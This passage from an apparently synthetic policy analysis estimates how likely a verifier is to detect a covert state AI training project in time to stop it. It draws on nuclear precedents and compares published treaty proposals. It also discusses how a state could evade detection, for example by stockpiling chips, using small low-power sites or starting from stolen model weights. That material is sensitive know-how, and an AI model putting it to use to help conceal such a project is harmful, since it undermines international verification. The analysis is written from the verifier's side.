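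| Power supply | 18–24 | 9.1% | Half | 4.6% |
| Training | 24–27 | 5.5% | None | 0% |
| Total | | 69% | | 59% |

The verifier would therefore detect 59% of projects early enough to stop them. A three-month response would give it until month 24 and raise the figure to 64%, while a twelve-month response would give it only until month 15 and lower the figure to 46%. The first six months of response time lower the figure by ten percentage points, and the next six lower it by another 13. The second drop is larger because a longer response starts to rule out detections during construction.

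The assumption that detections are spread evenly matters most when the response is slow. If every detection during construction came after month 15, when the chillers arrive, the result for a six-month response would still be 59%, but the result for a twelve-month response would fall from 46% to 30%.

These figures are as uncertain as the estimate they start from. If the 40–85% range for detection before completion shrank in the same proportion, the range for detection early enough for a six-month response to stop the run would be about 34–73%. The hazard rate of 0.35 per year suggested by past weapons programmes gives a 46% chance of detection by month 21, with a range of 30–65%.

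EASI also models uncertain response times as bell curves. If a response were equally likely to take three months or twelve, the chance of timely detection would be 55%, the average of the chances for those two response times.

A timely detection still might not stop the project. Sandia's training exercise *Path Analysis* (2011) multiplies the chance that guards interrupt an intruder by the chance that they then win the fight. By the same method, if governments had an 80% chance of acting effectively on a timely detection, they would stop 47% of projects. The figure would be about 50% if the 20% of failures were unrelated mistakes, such as a customs report that nobody forwarded, because governments could still act on a later detection. A lack of political will, however, would probably affect every detection of the same project.

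### How long each part of a response takes

After the first detection, the verifier has to analyse the evidence further, convince others, go through diplomacy or an inspection, and then act. Israel took about 17 months to do this after finding Syria's al-Kibar reactor. *Israeli intel on Syria reactor* (Ahronheim, 2018) reports that Israeli military intelligence had concluded by January 2006 that Syria was building a reactor, and identified the building that April. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had obtained photographs from inside by early 2007. According to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013), the head of the Mossad briefed the White House in April 2007, and Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007. The air force could strike within 12 hours of an order, so almost all of the 17 months was spent on confirmation and decisions.

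INSS's *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, by Amos Yadlin and David Siman-Tov, explains that Israeli analysts also had to predict how Syria would react. They judged that Syria's president would probably not go to war if Israel kept quiet about the attack and left him room to deny it. American and Israeli officials had the same facts but disagreed about how urgent the threat was, since Syria would still have needed a plant to extract plutonium and a missile to carry a warhead. American intelligence agencies were also cautious after their mistakes over Iraq.

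Israel might have acted sooner if it had needed to. Israel Hayom's *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (2018) reports that Israeli leaders timed the strike according to the pace of construction, because bombing a working reactor could have caused mass deaths. Intelligence analysts expected the reactor to start up in late 2007. The 17 months therefore reflect how long Israel thought it had, as well as how long the work took.

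Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in October 2003, about 14 months after its Natanz enrichment plant was exposed. A dissident group revealed the plant in August 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* (2023). Commercial satellite images confirmed its existence that December, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Milestones*, and the head of the IAEA went to Iran in February 2003, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Inspectors confirmed on 31 October that Iran was not feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges, but Iran had finished installing a chain of 164 of them that month, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Key events in the lead-up to and aftermath of the Iraq war*. Iran announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium, and the first UN sanctions came that December, more than four years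 after the plant's exposure.

Iran's Fordow plant was detected while it was still under construction, but the response failed to stop Iran from finishing it. By August 2012, Iran was enriching uranium there to 20%. The interim deal came in November 2013, 50 months after the public announcement in September 2009, according to the Arms Control Association timeline.

A treaty can speed up inspections by setting deadlines. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors seeking to enter a suspect site had up to 14 days to reach an agreement with Iran. A commission then had seven days to rule, and Iran had three more to comply. That makes 24 days, according to the Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, though the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* argues that Iran could have stretched the process to 54 days. If inspectors requested access to the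 example project on its first day of training, a 24-day delay would let the project do about 80 times the computing that the treaty draft permits. The draft's own deadlines add up to only six days, not counting the time the council takes to agree.

Inspections are only useful if governments will act on the results. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if the state expects the consequences to outweigh the gains from cheating. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, found that governments had gained many more tools for enforcing treaties since then, but that American evidence often failed to persuade allies. For example, the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast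 Asia. Roberts also noted that states rarely join a coalition against cheating that doesn't threaten them. A verifier that accuses a state too early may therefore spend months rebuilding its case.

The following breakdown is a judgement about how the months might add up.

| Part of the response | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further analysis | 2 weeks | 1 month | 3 months |
| Confirmation | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
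| Diplomacy or inspection | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
| Action | 2 weeks | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

Six months seems a reasonable response time if the treaty sets deadlines and its members have agreed in advance what to do about a violation. Without those arrangements, twelve months would be a better assumption, and past cases suggest even this may be optimistic. The response took 14 months at Natanz, which would give the example project a 41% chance of timely detection, and 17 months at al-Kibar, which would lower the chance to 33%.

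### Smaller projects take longer

A state could make its project harder to see by using fewer chips, but the training run would then take longer. Suppose the hazard rate during training is proportional to the size of the cluster raised to a power *a*. If the run needs a fixed amount of computing, its length is inversely proportional to size. Multiplying the two gives

total exposure during training ∝ sizeᵃ × size⁻¹ = sizeᵃ⁻¹.

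Using a smaller cluster raises the total chance of detection during training if *a* is less than 1, because the extra time outweighs the lower hazard rate, and reduces it if *a* is more than 1. The table starts from the example project's 15% chance of being detected during training.

| H100-equivalents | Length of run | Detected during training if *a* = 0.5 | Detected during training if *a* = 1.5 |
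|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 3 weeks | 8% | 28% |
| 100,000 | 3 months | 15% | 15% |
| 25,000 | 12 months | 28% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 30 months | 40% | 5% |

A cluster of 25,000 chips takes four times as long to finish the run. If *a* = 0.5, the hazard rate halves, so total exposure doubles. If *a* = 1.5, the hazard rate falls to an eighth, so total exposure halves. The value of *a* may be low for leaks by staff, since even a small project needs managers, guards and researchers. It may be high for satellite search, especially near the size below which a site doesn't need conspicuous cooling equipment.

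The simple rule leaves out the time a project spends preparing. Buying chips, building, and connecting power take 24 months in the example, and using fewer chips would not shorten all of this in proportion. If preparation still took 24 months, a smaller project would face a lower risk of detection throughout that period, whatever the value of *a*. If *a* were 0.5 at every stage, a project with 25,000 chips would face a 49% chance of timely detection with a six-month response, compared with 59% for the full-sized project. The state could do little better at that value of *a*, because with an even smaller cluster the longer run would start to outweigh the benefit. If *a* were 1.5, the chance for the 25,000-chip project would fall to 15%.

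Sharp size limits also make the rule inaccurate, since no single value of *a* can describe them. A site that shrinks from 130 MW to 30 MW still has a large cooling plant, so satellites might find it almost as easily. Satellite search becomes unreliable below about 10 MW. To stay under that level at a single site, the example project would have to use about 7,700 chips and train for more than three years. Shavit points out that old, unmonitored chips also set a minimum size for the runs a verifier can reliably detect. On a single cluster within the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the run would take about 1,500 years.

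Very long runs also waste time when algorithms are improving. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a state can finish sooner by delaying any run that would take more than about 11 months. For example, instead of starting a 30-month run now, it could wait 11 months and then finish in another 11 using better methods. This assumes the state can't switch methods partway through a run, but it suggests few covert projects would choose to train for several years.

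The trade-off is different if a project aims to make research progress rather than complete one run of a fixed size. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that a period of very rapid AI progress would be about six times slower with a tenth of the research computing, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held at other sizes, a smaller project would have more total exposure only if *a* were below about 0.8, rather than below 1.

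### What shortens the time available

Better algorithms could shorten the training run, but this would have little effect on timely detection as long as preparation still took 24 months. Assuming a response takes six months, cutting the run from 90 days to nine would lower the chance of timely detection only from 59% to 55%.

A state is more likely to use better algorithms to make the project smaller. Two years of algorithmic progress could shrink the example project to about 11,000 H100-equivalents. If computing per watt also improved at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 26% a year, the whole site would draw about 9 MW instead of 130 MW, just below the size at which satellite search becomes unreliable. A treaty that tracked new chips well could at least force the project to use older ones, which need more power.

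Limits on computing weaken for the same reason. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, needed only about 4×10²⁴ operations, four times the limit in their treaty draft. The example cluster could perform that many operations in just over a day, and 5,000 H100-equivalents could do it in 23 days. Better methods would produce a stronger model with the same amount of computing, so the draft also restricts research that contributes to frontier AI development.

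A state could also start from a model that somebody else had trained. If a stolen or openly released model let the project reach its goal with a tenth of the computing, the project could use 10,000 chips for the original 90 days and avoid most of the visible construction. Developers can't recall weights they have already published, even under a treaty, and a verifier might not know about a theft. The AI Futures Project says more work is needed on telling early whether developers can prevent theft, and on limiting how much a project could gain through distillation.

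If a state finishes some of the work before an agreement, the verifier loses its earliest chances to detect the project. The table below is based on an assumed 6% chance that the verifier detects a project through its stockpiled chips before any later stage begins.

| Situation | Detected before completion | In time, 3-month response | In time, 6-month response | In time, 12-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
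| Project starts after the agreement | 69% | 64% | 59% | 46% |
| Chips already stockpiled | 58% | 51% | 45% | 28% |
| Stockpiled chips, twenty small sites | 46% | 36% | 30% | 19% |
| Chips and building both ready | 36% | 25% | 15% | At most 6% |

If both the chips and the building were ready, the project would need only nine months to install the equipment and train its model. A verifier that needs six months to respond would have to detect the project within the first three months. A state might prepare such a building openly before the agreement by calling it an ordinary data centre, so inspectors should check large unfinished or empty sites as soon as the agreement takes effect.

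### What lengthens it

Hardware failures could add weeks to the training run. The example cluster would have about 47 interruptions a day. If each one stopped all the chips for three minutes, the cluster would lose a tenth of its time, and at ten minutes each it would lose a third. Losing a third would lengthen the run from 90 days to about 134, unless the assumed 40% utilisation already allowed for interruptions. The longer run would raise the chance of timely detection with a six-month response from 59% to about 61%.

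Secrecy could cause longer delays. The project can't advertise for cooling engineers, ask a supplier to send technicians, or replace a faulty part through the usual channels. Its managers also have to vet new staff and keep teams from learning about each other's work, which makes mistakes harder to notice. Nobody has published good figures for how much this would slow an AI project. But if secrecy doubled the construction stage from nine months to 18 and the hazard rate stayed the same, the chance of timely detection would rise from 59% to 73%. A delay would help the verifier less if the project sat idle and produced nothing new to detect.

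The verifier can sometimes delay the run through sabotage. In 2010 a security expert identified Stuxnet, a computer virus that was probably aimed at Natanz. A government can carry out sabotage without first convincing a treaty council, though it risks retaliation and may reveal what it knows. Sabotage during training that delayed the end of the run by six months would offset a six-month response time and return the chance of timely detection to 69%.

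### Where extra monitoring helps most

The table shows how many percentage points the chance of timely detection would rise by if the verifier improved its detection probability at one stage by ten percentage points, for example from 30% to 40%.

| Stage improved | 3-month response | 6-month response | 12-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip acquisition | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Construction | 6 | 6 | 5 |
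| Power supply | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extra monitoring would clearly help most during chip acquisition and construction. Chip tracking also has the most room for improvement. If better tracking raised the chance of detection at the first stage from 30% to 70%, the chance of timely detection would be 82% with a six-month response and 77% with a twelve-month one. The verifier would still have to find the site, which would often lengthen the response, but detection in the first nine months would leave at least 18 months for the search.

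Better monitoring of the training run can help detect a secret site early enough to stop the run only if the response takes less than three months. It is more useful at declared data centres, where inspectors may already be in the building and could investigate a suspicious power reading within days.

A faster response can help more than better sensors. Cutting the response time from twelve months to six would raise the chance of timely detection by 13 percentage points, more than a ten-point improvement at any single stage would. A further cut to three months would add about five points. Governments could prepare by agreeing on standards of evidence, keeping inspectors ready to travel, and deciding in advance which sanctions would follow a refusal.

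In Sandia's *Path Analysis* exercise, cutting the guards' response time from 146 seconds to 90 raised the chance of interrupting the intruder from 54% to 88%. A barrier that delayed the intruder by two minutes raised it to 99%, and adding a fence vibration sensor after the barrier was in place left it at 99%.

If the state has already stockpiled chips, extra monitoring would help most if it focused on construction. Assuming a response takes six months, a ten-point improvement in detecting construction would raise the chance of timely detection by eight points, compared with six for the same improvement in finding the stockpile. The verifier would gain most from images taken before the roof goes on and from early checks on orders for transformers and cooling equipment, because these can reveal the site while there is still time to act.

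## What published analyses conclude

A verifier that needs six months to respond would detect an estimated 59% of example projects early enough to stop them. Few published analyses give a comparable figure, because most address a different question. The most detailed, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, examines whether a covert project could overtake everyone else before an international deal had served its purpose.

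The scenario, published in July 2026, describes a deal called Plan A. From about 2030, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. They keep adding chips, but in the mid-2030s they pause AI development at roughly the level of top human experts and use those systems to work on safety until about 2040. A covert project matters in this scenario only if it gets ahead within roughly ten years.

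### How the Plan A estimates fit together

The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, assuming the United States does its own part competently. The estimate is from the team's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader of its follow-up post. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75% of the scenario's world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. With that total, the interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

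"Unambiguous evidence" is closer to confirmation than to detection. The estimate would include diverted chips even if American analysts strongly suspected the diversion and knew roughly where the chips had gone.

In a reply on the same post, someone evidently on the team adds that the 1.5 million figure does not yet account for later detection. In the branch of the scenario where China attempts a covert project, the project is fairly small, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the median. *Introducing Plan A* treats 1.5% of chips as possibly hidden, which is just above the top of the interval and so closer to a bad case than a typical one.

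The team estimates that progress is about six times slower with a tenth of the research computing. The table below extends that estimate to other ratios and shows how long a covert project of that size would need for work that takes a larger competitor one year. The middle column is based on the roughly half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents that go to AI research. The 15 million for a single developer is an assumption, chosen because it roughly reproduces the scenario's dates.

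| Hidden H100-equivalents | Against all AI research (100 million) | Against one developer (15 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 62 years | 14 years |
| 1.5 million | 26 years | 6 years |
| 3 million | 15 years | 3.5 years |

According to one reader, the covert project in the branch reaches superintelligence in about 2044, 14 years after the pause begins, while an unrestrained race reaches it in 2031. *Introducing Plan A* reports that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing, or 3 million H100-equivalents, would need more than a decade. That estimate fits the middle column but not the right-hand column.

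The right-hand column seems the fairer comparison, since no single developer would have all the world's research chips. It is also less reassuring, because a project with the median number of chips would finish in six years, well before 2040. The branch looks safe partly because its covert project is small.

The last estimate combines secrecy and speed. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the scenario as giving a covert project a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough. This figure is little help in estimating the chance of detection alone, because 9% of projects would succeed whether 30% stayed hidden and 30% of those were fast enough, or 90% stayed hidden and 10% of those were fast enough. Using more chips also makes a project faster but easier to find, so raising one chance lowers the other.

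### What the team calculated and what it judged

The AI Futures Project has models of AI progress and of secret sites, and it gives numerical ranges for diversion and for the slowdown from having fewer chips. It is less specific about finding a project that is already running. In the discussion of the scenario, it called detection of a 500,000-chip project "very likely" even without new technology, but said it was less sure of this.

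Past weapons programmes suggest that "very likely" is reasonable for a project that lasts ten years. Their overall hazard rate for detection, 0.13 per year, gives a 73% chance of detection within that time, and the 0.35 suggested for a large single AI site gives 97%. If a response took a year, the chances of detection in time to act would still be 69% and 96%. These figures are probably somewhat high, because projects that stay undetected for the first few years tend to be the best hidden.

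By 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that no covert project exists, because AI has given them reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing secrets. One of the scenario's writers estimated about a two-in-three chance of such lie detectors if AI stayed at the level of top experts. The same writer said the plan doesn't depend on lie detectors, but a government deciding today whether to sign would have to do without them for years.

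The AI Futures Project considers its analysis unfinished and thinks further work could improve it significantly. It says most of its uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. It also wants to know whether governments or companies could soon do something to make covert projects much less viable.

### Better algorithms could reach the covert project

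Plan A requires AI developers to publish their research, so a covert project could read nearly all of it. One reader asked why the project would then need more than ten years for work that the leading companies had been about to finish in one. The AI Futures Project replied that computing is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has far less of it. Because algorithms spread to covert projects in a way that chips don't, Plan A is designed to get most of its progress from adding chips, and it heavily limits new algorithms.

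This answer depends on how well the limits work. In the branch, the covert project has 1/200 as much computing as all legal AI research. If better algorithms kept cutting the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, then within five years 500,000 chips could do what required 100 million at the start. At half that speed, it would take just under ten years.

One critic in the discussion expects regulators to slow progress to about half speed at best. The critic imagines an understaffed American agency trying to decide whether an Indian company's new training method is a dangerous breakthrough, while also handling complaints about bias and about an ocean data centre that harms fish. The critic trusts governments far more to control chips and factories, which are physical objects. A podcast host who interviewed a member of the team says the interviewee agreed that regulators,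 and not just the duty to publish, would have to do most of the slowing.

A hidden project might gain less from published research than the calculation implies. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. If so, many new methods would help a small cluster little, and a covert project would lack the chips for the experiments needed to rediscover forbidden methods. The AI Futures Project also lists this as an open question, and would like to find ways to favour algorithms that work only at large scale. Nobody has measured how much of recent progress carries over to small clusters, so this is probably the weakest part of the case that covert projects would be too slow.

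### Cheating could pay even if the project fails

The scenario concludes from the figure of under 10% that a covert project would not be worth attempting. A reader who quotes this passage on the AI Futures Project's blog disagrees, arguing that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China would win by signing the deal and running a covert project even if the project failed.

China would get the slowdown just by signing. A covert project would add a small chance of victory, but also a risk that the United States finds out and abandons the deal, which would end the slowdown. The objection is therefore a better reason to expect China to sign than to cheat.

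A state might still want hidden chips as insurance, even if the project never came close to winning. If the deal collapsed for some other reason, the state would already have a working cluster and an experienced team.

The scenario's conclusion also depends on how much success is worth. Suppose 30% of projects stay hidden and 9% succeed. The penalty for exposure then has to be at least about 13% of the value of success (0.09 ÷ 0.7) to cancel the expected gain. Governments could probably impose a penalty that large if success meant a few years' lead in AI. But if it meant permanent dominance over every rival, a 9% chance might tempt a government whatever the penalty.

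### A small project matters more under a wider ban

The AI Futures Project concedes that its estimates fit Plan A better than they fit a general halt. It thinks a covert project with 100,000 chips, the size of the example project, would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has legal access to far more computing. Under an indefinite halt, which the team calls Plan S, the same project might matter a great deal. By 2040 it could have improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while nobody else had made progress.

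A critic who would rather dismantle the chip industry is less worried about hidden projects. The critic put the chance that espionage would expose one at over 70%, and expects that governments serious enough to destroy their own chip factories would then bomb it. The critic also believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If half failed every five years and the project could not replace them, 500,000 chips would shrink to about 72,000 after 14 years. Nobody in the discussion tested the five-year figure, and a state could keep spares or run its chips gently. Still, chip failures are a serious problem for a project that needs a decade, though they would hardly affect a three-month training run.

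Under Plan A, the world would also be full of AI chips and robots, which a state with a secretly superior AI might seize or redirect. Tom Davidson, another critic, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because developers could quickly turn them to dangerous research if the deal broke down. Without such hardware, a covert project would first have to build factories that others could see.

The team did not think the answer was obvious either way. The level of the legal limit probably matters most, because a state that could train the same model legally would have much less reason to hide. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set fixed limits, banning training runs above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The example project's run, at 3×10²⁶ operations, would break two of these bans and need only a licence under the other two proposals.

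### Hidden sites that nobody can rule out

Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic than the AI Futures Project. They say nobody can rule out the existence of sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively conceals them, although a site at the upper end, the size of the example project, would be difficult to hide.

The conclusion that a hidden site cannot be ruled out with full confidence does not establish how likely one is to stay hidden, because it would hold whether that chance was 1% or 50%. It is compatible with the estimate that 31% of example projects would still be hidden when training ended, and also with a much lower figure.

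Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding hidden sites the part of an agreement most likely to fail. If inspectors have trouble monitoring a declared data centre, they can have its power cut off. If governments can't track new chips, they can halt production at the few factories that make them. No such fallback exists for a building that nobody has found. Even so, they don't recommend putting most research into detection, because progress there may be harder than on the other two problems.

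These analyses assess only technical feasibility. They do not cover legal or commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, all of which would affect a real verifier.

### Six layers and a weak link

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. Three rely on technology in or around the chips, and three on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

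Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat picks the route with the lowest risk of detection, so a system is about as strong as its weakest part. Six layers therefore do not give six equally good chances of detecting a covert project. If inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden runs at declared sites but only 50% at secret ones, a state that knew this would build a secret site and face a 50% chance of being caught.

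The three technical layers counter secret sites mainly by keeping chips out of them, through chip tracking and chips or servers that will not run without proof of compliance. The verifier would therefore rely mostly on the three layers that involve people if a state had an old stockpile of chips.

If each of those three had an independent 20% chance of exposing a project, together they would have a 49% chance. The combined chance would be lower if one security service could defeat all three.

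Frontier AI projects have so far needed many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and these lists leave out many others, such as data-centre builders. Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over some of this work, which would leave fewer people who could reveal a hidden project.

The published analyses give no overall probability of detection, but they mention 90% as a level of confidence in compliance that a verifier might accept. That level is easier to reach than a 90% detection rate. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 25% chance that a state is running the example project. If it finds nothing in a search that would have caught 69% of such projects before completion, its confidence that the state is not running one rises from 75% to 91%.

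### Where they disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the questions.

| Analysis | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Could a covert project stay hidden and advance fast enough to win? | Under a 10% chance in its scenario |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Could a large hidden site exist without anyone finding it? | Yes, up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Baker and colleagues | Could states become confident that others are complying? | Yes, after much more research and testing |

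All three answers could be right. A state might hide 100,000 chips for years, as Koopmanschap and Barten fear, and still fall too far behind to win under Plan A. None of the three analyses estimates the chance of detecting a project in time to stop a particular training run, which a verifier would need to know if a single run were dangerous.

The analyses differ over how many chips could go missing. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit of a million is about 5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted, while the AI Futures Project's interval would give only 20,000 to 280,000. Part of the gap is a matter of definition. The million is an upper bound based on public information and covers every owner in the world, while the interval is for one country facing a competent search. But the AI Futures Project is also more optimistic about what governments could learn from sales records.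 Governments could test this with a trial audit, picking a few thousand chips at random from old invoices and checking how many they can find.

Another disagreement concerns lie detectors. The AI Futures Project thinks developing them faster would be good on balance, if developers worked openly enough that no company or government could keep the technology to itself. Baker and colleagues agree that it could help but decline to recommend it because of the risk of abuse.

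The analyses also differ on how long a verifier should wait before acting. The AI Futures Project's Plan A estimate counts chips as hidden until the evidence of them is unambiguous. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier respond to ambiguous signs in steps, first asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding closer monitoring, and finally demanding a temporary shutdown of suspect clusters or imposing partial penalties. If governments agreed to this in advance, a hidden project could no longer safely use some of the chips in the Plan A estimate.

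The analyses largely agree that hiding a dangerous project will get easier as algorithms and chips improve. *Introducing Plan A* warns that deals to prevent such projects become impossible once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could prevent violations indefinitely, and see verification as a way to understand new AI capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.
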